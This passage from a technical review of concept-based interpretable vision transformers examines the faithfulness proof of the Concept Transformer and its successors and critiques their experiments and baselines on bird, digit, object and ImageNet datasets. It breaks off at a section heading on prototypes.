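Rigotti and colleagues state their guarantee of faithfulness as Proposition 1. The proposition assumes that each concept k has a single preferred class m, the one with the largest value of βₖᵢ. If someone intervenes to set γₖ to zero and leaves the other relevance scores unchanged, the probability of class m must fall.

The proof takes a few lines. Let sᵢ be the score that class i gets from all the other concepts. Then

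Pr(m | x) = exp(sₘ + γₖβₖₘ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ + γₖβₖᵢ)

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(γₖβₖₘ) gives

Pr(m | x) = exp(sₘ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ − γₖ(βₖₘ − βₖᵢ))

When γₖ is zero, the denominator is the sum of exp(sᵢ). When γₖ is positive, the term for class m stays the same and every other term is smaller, because βₖₘ exceeds every other βₖᵢ. Setting a positive γₖ to zero therefore increases the denominator and lowers the probability of class m.

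The same steps show that Pr(m | x) rises whenever γₖ rises and the other relevance scores stay fixed. Rigotti and colleagues conclude that each relevance score correlates positively with the probability of its preferred class, and that the module meets the technical definition of faithfulness used by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. In 2025, Eggen and colleagues still described the module as designed to give explanations that are both faithful and plausible.

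### How far the guarantee reaches

Two concepts and two classes are enough to test the proposition. Let the relevance scores be γ = (0.6, 0.4). The β values of the two concepts are 1 and 5 for class A, and both are 0 for class B, so class A is the preferred class for both concepts.

| | γ₁ | γ₂ | Score of A | Pr(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.931 |
| Concept 1 deleted | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.881 |
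| Concept 1 deleted, attention renormalised | 0 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.993 |
| Concept 2 deleted | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.646 |
| Concept 2 deleted, attention renormalised | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.731 |

Deleting concept 1 lowers Pr(A) from 0.931 to 0.881, as the proposition requires. But the remaining relevance scores then sum to only 0.4, whereas softmax scores always sum to one. If we rescale them to sum to one, concept 2 receives all the attention and Pr(A) rises to 0.993. The softmax would do the same rescaling if we removed concept 1 and reran the module on a single patch.

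The two results differ because they use different baselines. Attention to concept 1 favours class A compared with no attention in its place, but works against class A compared with the same attention going to concept 2. With two classes and renormalised attention, deleting a concept lowers the probability of A only if the concept's β value for A, relative to B, is above the current weighted average. Concept 1 has a value of 1 and the average is 2.6, so deleting it raises the probability of A. The comparison with no attention is more artificial, since attention in this module always goes to some concept.

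The table also casts doubt on the link with the earlier definition of faithfulness. To test whether relevance scores reflect true importance, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remove features, measure how far the probability of the predicted class drops, and correlate the drops with the scores. In the example, removing the concept with relevance 0.6 causes a drop of 0.050, while removing the concept with relevance 0.4 causes a larger drop of 0.285. Attention scores alone can therefore put the concepts in the wrong order, so a reader needs the products of γ and β, which are 0.6 and 2.0 here, to tell which concept mattered more.

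The proposition also covers only each concept's preferred class, which may not be the class the model predicts. If the preferred class of "black wing" is crow and the model predicts blackbird, deleting "black wing" must lower the probability of crow but may raise or lower the probability of blackbird. With one attention head, if there are more classes than concepts, some classes cannot be the preferred class of any concept. In the bird experiment below, which has 108 concepts and 200 species, this is true of at least 92 species, and the proposition gives no guarantee about the prediction when the model predicts one of them.

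The guarantee also covers only the last layer, so it cannot show that a concept matches its name. The proof would still hold if someone swapped the names "black wing" and "yellow beak", or if the model had been trained without concept annotations.

### The explanation loss

Rigotti and colleagues train the attention with human annotations. For each training image they supply a target matrix H of the same shape as A, which records how much attention each patch should give to each concept. The training loss is then

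L = L_cls + λ‖A − H‖²_F

where L_cls is the usual classification loss. The second part is the explanation loss. It takes the difference between A and H in every cell, squares it and adds up the results (the subscript F stands for Frobenius, the name of this way of measuring a matrix). The constant λ sets its weight, and when λ is zero the network ignores the annotations and learns from the class labels alone.

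In the example from the first section, patch 1 had attention of 0.88 to the wing and 0.12 to the beak, and patch 2 had 0.50 to each. If patch 1 shows the wing and patch 2 the beak, the target rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The explanation loss is 0.12² + 0.12² + 0.50² + 0.50² ≈ 0.53. Nearly all of it comes from patch 2, so the training step mainly shifts patch 2's attention from the wing towards the beak.

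The target for the attention comes from human knowledge of the task. For birds, this knowledge is a set of annotations of each bird's attributes and the positions of its body parts. For digits, it is the identity of the digit. Because softmax attention weights sum to one, a patch that shows both a black wing and a striped wing cannot give full weight to both attributes, so the loss cannot reach zero unless the target divides the weight between them.

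The penalty came from work on language models. *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers* (Deshpande and Narasimhan, 2020) used it to push attention heads towards fixed patterns, such as every word attending to the next one. Trained language models tend to develop patterns like these on their own, so supplying them from the start speeds up training. After a day of training, the loss of a 16-layer model had fallen from 11 to 2.5 with the guidance, but only to 6.5 without it.

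Deshpande and Narasimhan wanted faster training, not explanations, and they gradually reduced the weight of the penalty to zero. In the Concept Transformer the weight stays constant, because the guided attention is itself the explanation. The patterns Deshpande and Narasimhan imposed helped the network learn even though they had little to do with the meaning of the text. An improvement from guided attention in the accuracy figures below therefore does not, on its own, show that the classifier has learned what the concepts mean.

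The explanation loss compares attention with human annotations, so it measures only plausibility. A network could match those annotations by recognising the species, as it could with the labels of a concept bottleneck model.

### Concepts with and without a location

Rigotti and colleagues use separate modules for local and whole-image concepts, each with its own concept embeddings and projections. Local concepts describe a part of the bird, such as a black eye or a yellow forehead, while whole-image concepts describe the entire bird, such as its primary colour or a perching-like shape. In the local module, the patch tokens supply the queries as described above. In the whole-image module, the only query comes from the CLS token, so P is 1 and the relevance scores are the attention weights of that query.

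The model averages the class scores of the two modules. (The published code adds them, which doubles the scores but doesn't change their order.) Each concept therefore still contributes its relevance score times a constant, and the classifier is still a logistic regression, with more inputs.

Whole-image concepts have no attention map, because the CLS token combines information from the entire picture. Whole-image and local concepts are also handled by separate modules, each with its own softmax, so relevance scores are normalized only within a module. *Concept-Centric Transformers*, which reuses the same attributes, reports 13 whole-image concepts and 95 local ones. Attention spread evenly would give each whole-image concept a relevance of about 0.077 and each local concept about 0.011. A score of 0.05 is therefore below average for "primary colour: black" but well above average for "eye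 colour: black", so scores from the two modules should not be ranked together.

### Handwritten digits: odd because it is a 7

The simplest experiment uses a task from *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021). The network has to decide whether a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset is even or odd, and the concepts are the ten digits. The right explanation is known in advance. For example, an image should be classified as odd because it shows a 7. Barbiero and colleagues wanted a network they could extract logical rules from, and theirs recovered the correct rule, that a number is odd when it is a 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9.

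Rigotti and colleagues placed their module on a small network that combines convolution with attention, and treated all ten digits as whole-image concepts. With 7,000 training images, accuracy was 99 per cent with or without the explanation loss (λ = 2 or λ = 0). With 100 to 500 images, the explanation loss raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

Part of this gain is expected, because the version with the explanation loss is trained on the identity of every digit, while the other is trained only on whether each digit is even or odd. The experiment shows that the module can use the additional labels, and that they matter most when there are few training images.

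Attention to the digits can also help to trace mistakes. The network classified one 8 as odd after giving some attention to 8 but more to 9. The image does look somewhat like a 9. A person can see from the attention scores that the network mistook the 8 for a 9 and then correctly applied the rule that 9 is odd.

Such a check works only if someone looks at the concepts, because many errors in them don't change the final answer. If the network mistakes an 8 for a 6, it still gives the right answer, "even". Accuracy on the task can therefore overstate how well the network identifies its concepts. *Concept-Centric Transformers* later found this on a similar task with photographs, where the module chose the right group for 92.1 per cent of images but the right member of the group for only 73.3 per cent.

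### Everyday objects: better concepts, the same accuracy

aPY (Attribute Pascal and Yahoo) is a dataset of everyday objects in 32 classes, such as animals, vehicles and furniture. It has 64 attributes, including "wheel", "furry" and "shiny", and a typical object has about 20 of them. The annotations do not give their positions, so Rigotti and colleagues used only whole-image concepts. They cut out each object, discarded the 989 objects that had no attributes, and kept 14,350. They then trained the model with five values of λ.

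| λ | Concept error | Accuracy on aPY (per cent) | Accuracy on the Pascal part (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 61.2 | 84.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 60.1 | 85.1 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 61.3 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 61.5 | 85.8 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 61.2 | 85.4 |

The concept error is the mean squared difference between the model's concept scores and the annotations. It fell from 0.246 to 0.060, while accuracy varied by at most 1.4 percentage points on the whole dataset and 1.1 on the Pascal part. Rigotti and colleagues describe the fall as about one order of magnitude, although it is a factor of four. They repeated the experiment with six random seeds and found the same pattern.

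If the targets are 1 for a present attribute and 0 for an absent one, a model that scored every attribute at 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. The concept scores at λ = 0 would then be about as far from the annotations as a constant guess. The same assumption implies that the attributes did not share a single softmax, because with 20 of 64 attributes present and scores that sum to 1, the error could not fall below about 0.28. The aPY model probably scored each attribute separately, in which case its relevance scores measure presence more directly than those in the derivation.

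Encouragingly, the model's concepts came much closer to the annotations without lowering its accuracy. As with BotCL, however, accuracy does not show whether the concepts are right, because the model classified about as well when its scores were almost unrelated to the attribute names as when they matched them fairly closely.

Rigotti and colleagues also looked at individual images. The model detected "wheel", "door" and "shiny" for a car, and "snout" for a dog. All of these were visible in the images, but the annotators had not marked them. In another image, the model misclassified a bottle as a person and detected a head, a torso, skin and cloth. Rigotti and colleagues consider this coherent, because an object with a head and a torso would be a person.

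Another possible explanation for both cases is that the backbone recognises "car" or "person" first and then produces all the attributes that usually go with that class. It would then report wheels for any car, including wheels that the annotators forgot to mark, and a torso for anything it classified as a person. The class may therefore have determined the concepts earlier in the network, even though the module's last step uses the concepts to determine the class. The examples fit both explanations, and a photograph of a car whose wheels are out of view would help to tell them apart.

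### Birds: a large gain over a weak starting point

For CUB, Rigotti and colleagues reduced the 312 attributes to 108. For each species, they kept the attributes present in at least 45 per cent of its photographs, then dropped any attribute kept for fewer than nine species. Like the majority vote that Koh and colleagues used, this filter selects attributes typical of a species. The backbone is a vision transformer. The explanation loss also uses the positions of the body parts.

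With concept annotations, the model classified 88.0 per cent of the test photographs correctly, with a reported spread of 0.4 points. Without them it reached 76.9 per cent, with a spread of 3 points. The difference is 11.1 points, although Rigotti and colleagues give the gain as 8.2 points in their text. *Concept-Centric Transformers* later reported 86.4 per cent for a re-run of the version with annotations.

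Both versions of the module in this comparison let the classifier use only the relevance scores, but in the weaker version no annotations guide what those scores should capture. The gain therefore shows that the module needs the annotations on this dataset. It does not show whether the module with annotations is more accurate than the same vision transformer with an ordinary classifier head. Other researchers made that comparison in 2025.

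Rigotti and colleagues compared the Concept Transformer with 16 other models. It scored higher than all of them, including a standard convolutional network without built-in explanations (85.1 per cent), ProtoPNet (84.8) and the best of the 16, MA-CNN (86.5). Its training procedure is also simpler than many of theirs. But the other models' figures come from earlier publications on convolutional networks, so the difference may be due to the vision transformer, its pretraining or the new classifier head.

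The annotations may help with birds and not with everyday objects because the bird dataset has less data per class. CUB provides about 30 training photographs of each species, and many of the species look alike. aPY averages more than 400 objects per class, and its classes are as different as cars and dogs. The digit experiment is consistent with this explanation, since the gain vanished as the training set grew. However, the bird annotations also include positions, which the aPY annotations lack, so the difference could come from scarcer data, richer labels, or both.

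It is also unclear what the model gains from the bird annotations. Annotations that most birds of a species share are nearly a second species label. They also show which species resemble each other, since two kinds of warbler will share many annotations, and this information alone could raise accuracy.

In one example, the model misclassified a Scarlet Tanager as a Summer Tanager. The bird's black upper parts, which are essential for recognising the species, are not fully visible in the photograph. The attention also missed "wing colour: black" and went to "shape: perching-like", which Rigotti and colleagues describe as typical of the Summer Tanager. A birdwatcher would accept the missing black as a reason for the mistake, but the shape is a weaker reason because Scarlet Tanagers also perch. If that concept counts in favour of the Summer Tanager, the weight probably reflects how often annotators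 chose the term for each species.

### Changing the picture

Proposition 1 covers only changes to the relevance scores. In two further tests, Rigotti and colleagues changed the image, so these tests also involved the backbone.

When a photograph of a cardinal was recoloured from red to blue, the Concept Transformer's attention moved from "forehead colour: red" to "forehead colour: blue", among other shifts, and its prediction changed from cardinal to Indigo Bunting, a blue bird. In this single example, the concept scores responded to colour as their names imply. But the recolouring was not confined to the forehead, so the test cannot show that the forehead concept depends on the forehead. A unit that responded to blue anywhere on the bird would have behaved the same way.

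The other test, run on many CUB images, inserts whole patches, starting with the one that gives the most attention to any single concept. The chance of a correct classification reached half its maximum after 34 patches, compared with 60 when the patches were added in random order. The attention weights appear to pick out parts of the image that help the classifier, which is evidence that the attention maps are faithful about location.

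However, random order is an easy baseline to beat. Birds tend to fill a compact part of the picture, so almost any method that finds the bird would do better. The ordering also uses only the largest weight of each patch and ignores which concept received it, so shuffling the concept names would not change the result.

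## Concept-Centric Transformers, 2023 to 2024

The Concept Transformer uses the same embedding for a concept, such as "black wing", in every image. *Concept-Centric Transformers*, by Jinyung Hong, Keun Hee Park and Theodore Pavlic of Arizona State University, introduces a model that recomputes this vector for each image. The model joins slot attention to the final linear step of the Concept Transformer.

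*Concept-Centric Transformers* argues that a fixed vector cannot capture which parts of an image matter for a concept. In three photographs of a Winter Wren, for example, the patches that show the main body colour are in different places. The argument is only partly convincing, because the Concept Transformer compares its fixed embedding with every patch and can match a brown body anywhere in the image. A vector recomputed for each image should help more when a concept's appearance changes, as when black feathers look grey in bright sun.

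The design borrows from global workspace theory, an account of human cognition in which many specialised processes compete to write to a small shared memory, whose contents are then broadcast to all of them. Earlier researchers had built neural networks this way, hoping that a small memory would make the modules specialise. In *Concept-Centric Transformers*, the specialised processes are the modules of the backbone and the shared memory is a set of concept slots. The model writes and broadcasts once before classifying the image, whereas the original scheme repeats the cycle.

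### From patches to slots and back

The first attention step writes to the memory by applying slot attention to the patch tokens, so the slots supply the queries and compete for each patch. The module then adds a learned position embedding to each slot, determined by the slot's number, so that the slots are distinguishable in the next step.

In the second step, the patch tokens supply the queries and the finished slots supply the keys and values, the reverse of the first step. The module then computes the class scores as the Concept Transformer does.

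In the paper's formula, this second softmax runs over the patches. Each concept's weights would then add up to one before the averaging, so every concept would get the same relevance score in every image. The relevance scores in the paper's examples vary, so the softmax presumably runs over the concepts, as in the Concept Transformer.

Hong, Park and Pavlic tried three versions of slot attention for the first step. The original version draws its starting slots at random from one distribution, and they ran it for one round. I-SA changes how the training signal passes through the rounds, and BO-QSA gives each slot its own learned starting vector. They ran I-SA and BO-QSA for three rounds each.

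Slots with random starting values can swap contents between images, so learned starting values matter if concept 7 is to mean the same thing in every image. The position embedding cannot prevent the swapping, because the module adds it after the slots have divided up the image. BO-QSA learns the starting values, which can bias slot 7 toward the same kind of content from the beginning, and it was the best version on ImageNet.

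Some of the experiments hardly use competition between slots. For whole-image concepts on a vision transformer, the module's only input is the CLS token. With one token, rescaling each slot's weights across the input sets every weight to 1, so every slot receives the same content. In the version with random starts, only the position embedding then separates the slot for "boy" from the slot for "shark", and that embedding is as fixed as the concept embeddings it was meant to improve on. Any gain in these experiments must come from something other than slots dividing up the image.

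### The sparsity loss

When concept labels exist, the model uses the same explanation loss as the Concept Transformer. *Concept-Centric Transformers* adds a second penalty that needs no labels. It is the entropy of the attention weights a in the second step, averaged over all the entries of the attention matrix A:

L_sparse = (1/|A|) Σ −a log a

A patch with its attention split evenly between two concepts adds 0.69 to the sum. The patch from the first section, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12, adds 0.37, and a patch with all its attention on one concept adds nothing. The loss therefore pushes each patch's attention toward a single concept, which makes the explanations shorter. It does not affect which concept that is, and unlike BotCL's consistency loss, it does not train a concept to respond to similar things in different images.

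The full training loss is the class loss plus weighted explanation and sparsity losses. When there are no labels for the explanation loss, its weight is zero. The sparsity loss is meant to replace it in that case, but the appendix of *Concept-Centric Transformers* lists a sparsity weight of zero for ImageNet too. The ImageNet results below therefore come from training with the class loss alone.

### Class weights that change with the image

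Hong, Park and Pavlic write that their module is faithful by design because it satisfies Proposition 1 of the Concept Transformer. Their equation for the class probabilities has the same form as before, with relevance scores γ that depend on the image x and class weights β that appear not to. But β is the product of the slot values and the output matrix, and the slots are computed from the image. Written out in full, the score is

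score of class i = Σₖ γₖ(x) βₖᵢ(x)

The proof of Proposition 1 still works for a single image if the slots stay fixed. Setting a concept's relevance score to zero must then lower the probability of its preferred class. However, the preferred class can change from one image to the next. Suppose "black wing" has a relevance of 0.7 in two photographs. In one, its weights are 3 for crow and 1 for blackbird, so it adds 2.1 to crow and 0.7 to blackbird. In the other, the weights are reversed, so it favours blackbird. The proposition holds for both photographs, but it no longer links "black wing" to one particular bird.

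The image now also affects the prediction in two ways, through the relevance scores and through the features held in the slots. If every patch of every image attended only to slot 7, the relevance scores would be identical for all images. A Concept Transformer would then give every image the same class scores, so the class loss would push it to use other concepts. The slot-based model could still classify well, because slot 7 holds features of the image and β₇ changes with them. Its sparsity loss would be zero, the best possible value. Nothing suggests that the trained models were this extreme, but the example shows that the relevance scores are no longer a concept bottleneck.

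The bird version of the Concept Transformer has 108 concepts and 200 species, so each attention head uses the same table of 21,600 weights for every photograph, with one weight for each concept and species. Someone could study this table before the model processed a new photograph and ask, for example, why "perching-like" has a higher weight for one tanager than for another. When the weights come from slots, each photograph has its own table, which makes it much harder to learn how the model works in general. Averaging the tables over a test set would show what was typical there, but the next photograph might depart from the average. Unlike SENN, whose coefficients also vary, the slot-based model has no penalty to keep its weights stable.

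The labelled bird model uses slots only for the 13 whole-image concepts. Its 95 local concepts have fixed learned vectors, as in the Concept Transformer.

### The right group for the wrong reason

CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, which form 20 superclasses of five. The superclass "people", for example, contains "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman". The task is to predict the superclass, and the 100 fine classes serve as the concepts. Hong, Park and Pavlic took the concept with the most attention as the model's prediction of the fine class. They trained the Concept Transformer and BotCL themselves, but took the figures for MultiplexNet, which builds logical rules into its training, from an earlier publication.

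| Accuracy in per cent | Backbone | Superclass | Fine class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer | ViT-Tiny | 86.2 | – |
| MultiplexNet | Wide ResNet | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| BotCL | ResNet | 56.9 | – |
| Concept Transformer | ViT-Tiny | 92.1 | 73.3 |
| Concept-centric, original slot attention | ViT-Tiny | 92.6 | 80.3 |
| Concept-centric, I-SA | ViT-Tiny | 92.8 | 83.3 |
| Concept-centric, BO-QSA | ViT-Tiny | 93.0 | 83.4 |

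The concept models score six or seven points higher than their own backbone in an unequal comparison. They learn from all 100 fine labels through the explanation loss, while the plain transformer is trained only on the 20 superclass labels. A fairer baseline would be a plain transformer trained on the fine classes, with each prediction converted to its superclass.

*Bi-ICE* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which presents a successor with nearly the same two attention steps, provides most of that baseline. It reports that a plain ViT-Tiny trained on the 100 classes reached 84.9 per cent accuracy. Every correct fine class implies a correct superclass. If half of the errors also fell within the right superclass, as when the network mistakes a boy for a baby, its superclass accuracy would be about 92.5 per cent. The extra labels could therefore explain nearly all of the advantage.

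BotCL's 56.9 per cent is weak evidence about that design. The margin of error was 10 points, and *Concept-Centric Transformers* lists only 10 concepts for the 20 superclasses in its appendix, whereas Wang and colleagues had used 50 for photographs. BotCL also has no loss that could use the fine labels.

Comparing the last two columns is more informative. The Concept Transformer's two figures differ by 18.8 points, so on at least 18.8 per cent of images, or one in five of its correct answers, it gave the right answer while attending most to a wrong concept. The best slot version did this on at least 9.6 per cent of images, or about one in ten of its correct answers.

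In one photograph of a boy, the Concept Transformer paid most attention to "baby" and correctly answered "people". In another photograph, it mistook a shark for a ray, which belongs to the same superclass. The slot-based model chose the correct concepts, "boy" and "shark". Hong, Park and Pavlic suggest that the Concept Transformer may be hallucinating concepts to achieve a high superclass accuracy. However, ordinary confusion between similar classes would produce the same errors, and only the explanation loss discourages it, because different concepts can give the same class score. For example, if "baby" and "boy" each add 5 times their attention to the score for "people", attention of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the same score as attention of 0.1 and 0.9.

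Over three random seeds, the Concept Transformer's margin of error was 2.9 points on the fine classes but 0.2 on the superclasses. Networks with almost the same superclass accuracy evidently gave the right concept at different rates, so that accuracy alone is not enough to tell which network's explanations to trust.

The slot-based model also attends to fewer concepts, which *Concept-Centric Transformers* treats as a sign of more confident and robust decisions. But attention can concentrate on the wrong concept, and the sparsity loss rewards concentration either way.

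### ImageNet without concept labels

The first 200 classes of ImageNet had no concept labels, so the concept models had to learn 50 concepts of their own. With a ViT-Small backbone, the plain transformer reached 83.3 per cent, the slot-based model 83.7 per cent and the Concept Transformer 27.0 per cent.

The slots probably account for some of this gap. Without annotations, a Concept Transformer must learn 50 fixed vectors whose attention weights separate 200 classes, while the slot-based model can also pass image features through the slots. But BotCL had reached 79.5 per cent on the same number of classes with 50 concept activations and a smaller convolutional backbone, so a narrow layer doesn't have to hurt performance this much.

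Training may be the larger problem. According to the appendix of *Concept-Centric Transformers*, all three models trained for ten epochs (passes through the training images), but the Concept Transformer's learning rate was half that of the other two because Hong, Park and Pavlic reused the rate from the bird experiments. The Concept Transformer may therefore have needed more training. Its failure under these settings does not show that fixed embeddings cannot work without labels.

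The slot-based model's small lead over the plain transformer backbone did not hold at every scale. With 50 concepts, the model matched or trailed the backbone at about 800 classes and above. Increasing the number of concepts to 150 put it ahead again on all 1,000 classes.

### Birds, and the missing baseline

On CUB, *Concept-Centric Transformers* reports accuracy of up to 91.2 per cent with concept labels and 90.9 per cent without them. In its re-run, the Concept Transformer scored 86.4 per cent. The highest figures come from choosing among three large backbones, including Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within local windows, and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

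It is unclear whether the two methods used the same backbone. According to the appendix, they differed only in their learning rates, which suggests that the Concept Transformer ran on ViT-Large, but its backbone is not named. The ViT-Large version with the original slot attention scored 90.0 per cent, which is the figure to compare with 86.4. The bird results also include no plain ViT-Large or Swin, and most of the other models compared use older, smaller convolutional networks.

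The successor again provides the missing comparisons. In each comparison below, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the same backbone once with an ordinary classifier head and once with the *Bi-ICE* module.

| Accuracy in per cent | Plain backbone | *Bi-ICE*, no concept labels | *Bi-ICE*, concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ViT-Large | 87.7 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.7 |
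| CIFAR-100, 100 classes, ViT-Tiny | 84.9 | 85.1 | – |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, ViT-Small | 76.5 | 76.4 | – |

The concept module barely changes accuracy on most of these tasks, which is a good result for a module meant to add explanations. The exception is ViT-Large on CUB, where it adds 2.6 points. Even without the module, ViT-Large is more accurate than the re-run Concept Transformer, so much of the advantage over older models probably came from the backbone.

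Concept labels add only 0.2 or 0.3 points to the accuracy of Concept-Centric Transformers, compared with 11.1 in the original Concept Transformer experiments on birds. This is probably because the slots carry image features to the classifier whether or not the learned concepts match the labeled ones. Users can therefore do without costly annotations, but high accuracy no longer depends on the model detecting labeled concepts such as a black wing.

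Giving labels too much weight can even reduce accuracy. In *Concept-Centric Transformers*, accuracy on bird images was highest with an explanation-loss weight between 0 and 10 and fell steadily above that range.

Hong, Park and Pavlic also compare explanations for individual birds. The Concept Transformer classified several photographs of a Brandt's Cormorant as a Pelagic Cormorant, and it assigned three photographs of one warbler species to three different species. The slot-based model classified all of them correctly and gave consistent whole-image concepts. Consistency within a species is desirable, but a network that recognised the species before assigning concepts would be just as consistent. The selection of examples also favours the slot-based model, although the appendix includes photographs that both models got wrong.

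### Concepts learned without names

To see what the slots learn without labels, Hong, Park and Pavlic trained a model with 20 concepts on 50 bird species and inspected its attention maps. Some maps highlight a part of the bird, such as the feet or the beak. Several trace the outline of the whole bird, and concept 2 identifies seagulls by highlighting the background around them. They describe concept 11 as the head of red parrots, but CUB contains no parrots, which shows that names people assign afterwards by looking at pictures can be imprecise.

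In the *Bi-ICE* experiments, Hong and colleagues trained 30 small models on groups of related ImageNet classes, such as fish or antelopes. With five concepts, two were typically redundant, and with ten, four were. The redundant concepts marked irrelevant areas or a few scattered dots.

They also tested whether the relevance scores matter to the prediction. On 50 bird species, with 20 unlabelled concepts, deleting concepts in order of importance lowered accuracy faster than deleting them at random, and the drop was steeper in models with a heavier sparsity loss. Adding concepts in order of importance also raised accuracy faster than adding them at random. This is direct evidence that the scores identify concepts the classifier uses. The algebra alone could not show this for slots whose weights keep changing. However, a concept that detects the background could pass the test as easily as one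 that detects a wing.

*Concept-Centric Transformers* lists two limitations. Concepts can only add to or subtract from a class score, so the final step ignores relations between them. The bird model, for instance, learns whole-image and local concepts in parallel as if they were independent, although a bird whose primary colour is black is more likely to have a black wing. Hong, Park and Pavlic propose a recurrent unit that would let the two groups influence each other. This might model birds better, but readers could no longer calculate a concept's contribution with one multiplication.

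The other limitation is the quality of the attention maps for concepts learned without labels. Concept-Centric Transformers suggests that more sophisticated losses could improve these maps, such as those BotCL uses to keep each concept consistent across images and distinct from the others.

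## Learned queries and prototypes on pretrained vision transformers, 2024 to 2025

Most of the models described so far train the backbone together with the concept module. By 2024, researchers could start from vision transformers such as DINO and DINOv2, which learn from unlabeled images and produce patch tokens that already differ between the parts of an object. Four designs from 2024 and 2025 take a pretrained network and build a classifier around a small set of learned vectors. INTR and Prompt-CAM add a query for each class, while ComFe and ProtoViT add prototypes, which the model compares with regions of the image. All four learn from class labels alone, so they need no costly annotations of traits such as wings and beaks, but their queries and prototypes also come without trait names.

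### A query for each class

In INTR (Interpretable Transformer), each class has a learned query that gathers evidence for that class from the image. Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis*, built it from DETR, an object detector with a convolutional backbone followed by a transformer encoder and decoder. DETR's decoder takes one query per candidate object, and INTR replaces these with one query per class, or 200 for CUB. In each of six decoder layers, the queries exchange information through self-attention and then collect image features through cross-attention. The last layer outputs a vector zᵢ for each class i, and the class's score is the dot product of zᵢ with a learned vector w shared by all classes. Training updates the whole network with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability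 of the correct class.

The purpose of the shared vector is to make the attention informative. In an ordinary classifier, every class has its own weight vector. The backbone could then encode "crow" in every patch token, and the crow weights would detect it wherever the attention fell. A shared w rules this out, at least in a simplified model. With one cross-attention step and one attention head,

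score of class i = Σₚ αᵢₚ sₚ

where αᵢₚ is the attention of class i's query to position p, and sₚ is the dot product of w with the value at that position. SCOUTER's class scores have the same form, so here too, two classes can differ in score only if their attention differs. When Paul and colleagues gave each class its own weight vector instead, the attention maps in their examples became less distinct and less consistent between photographs.

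The full model is less constrained than this formula. In a standard decoder layer, a residual connection adds each query to its attention output, and a small network then transforms the sum. Because the queries differ between classes, the vectors zᵢ can differ even if all classes attend to the same places. The small network could combine a class query with a summary of the whole image, which would work much like a separate weight vector for each class. The shared w therefore encourages distinct attention but does not guarantee it, and the full model's prediction is not an additive function of its attention weights.

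Prompt-CAM (Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group at Ohio State University, gets a similar effect without a decoder. It freezes a pretrained vision transformer and inserts one learned vector per class, called a prompt, next to the patch tokens at the input of the last layer. There each prompt attends to the patches as the CLS token would, and a shared vector w again turns the prompt's output into a class score. The earlier layers receive other learned prompts, which belong to no class and adapt the frozen backbone to the dataset. Training updates only the prompts and w, with cross-entropy as the only loss. For CUB and a twelve-layer backbone, the 2,400 prompts have about 1.8 million parameters in total, compared with about 86 million in the backbone.

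Chowdhury and colleagues also tried inserting the class prompts earlier. The more layers the prompts passed through, the more diffuse their attention maps became and the lower the accuracy fell. The paper's mathematical argument for the shared vector has the same gap as INTR's, since both leave out the residual connection and the small network.

### From attention heads to traits

In both INTR and Prompt-CAM, the attended unit is a class, named by its class label. Traits appear in the individual attention heads. INTR has eight heads per layer and the main version of Prompt-CAM has twelve, and each head produces a separate map for each class. On photographs of the Painted Bunting, one INTR head consistently marks the tail pattern and another marks the breast colour. The training losses don't assign traits to heads, so a person has to look at each head's maps and name what they have in common.

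Prompt-CAM includes a procedure for finding the attention heads that matter to a prediction. It replaces one head's attention for the correct class with uniform attention over all patches and recomputes the class score. After trying every head, it keeps the replacement that lowers the score least, and it repeats this until the prediction changes. For most CUB species, about four of the twelve heads mattered. On cardinals, the two most important heads highlighted the black pattern on the face and the red breast. Because the procedure intervenes on the model, it provides better evidence of faithfulness than the attention maps alone. It shows that the class score depends on where a head attends, but not whether it depends on the colour, shape or some other feature at that location.

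Editing a photograph can help show whether a model uses a particular trait. The INTR and Prompt-CAM papers both removed the red wing patches from a photograph of a Red-winged Blackbird. INTR no longer recognised the species, and Prompt-CAM changed its prediction to Bronzed Cowbird. INTR also misclassified a Baltimore Oriole as an Orchard Oriole after a change to its belly colour. These edits are more specific than recolouring a whole cardinal, as in the Concept Transformer experiments, and they suggest that the models use the edited traits. However, the examples are hand-picked, and an ordinary classifier might have changed its prediction too.

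The larger tests are harder to interpret. On CUB, INTR's maps scored 0.786 for insertion and 0.01 for deletion, against 0.610 and 0.31 for the heat-map method Grad-CAM. But Paul and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 to score both sets of maps. The scores show that INTR highlights regions that affect the ResNet's predictions, but they are weak evidence that those regions affect INTR's own. Prompt-CAM scored 0.61 and 0.09, and the best of three heat-map methods scored 0.54 and 0.13. Those methods explained a different classifier, a linear one on the same backbone, so this comparison is open to the same doubt as SCOUTER's.

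Chowdhury and colleagues also asked people unfamiliar with the methods to check whether traits that experts use to identify a species, such as "orange belly", were visible in the highlighted regions. Participants found 60.5 per cent of the traits in Prompt-CAM's maps, compared with 39.1 and 30.4 per cent for two prototype-based models, TesNet and ProtoConcepts. The test measures plausibility, and it favours maps that cover more of the bird, because a trait counts as found whenever it lies inside a highlighted region.

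INTR's explanation of a photograph can also change when the list of possible classes changes, even if the predicted class stays the same. When Paul and colleagues left only two very similar butterfly species in the comparison, INTR's attention moved to small details of the wing pattern that biologists use to tell them apart. Such a focused comparison is useful to a biologist.

### Matching parts to prototypes

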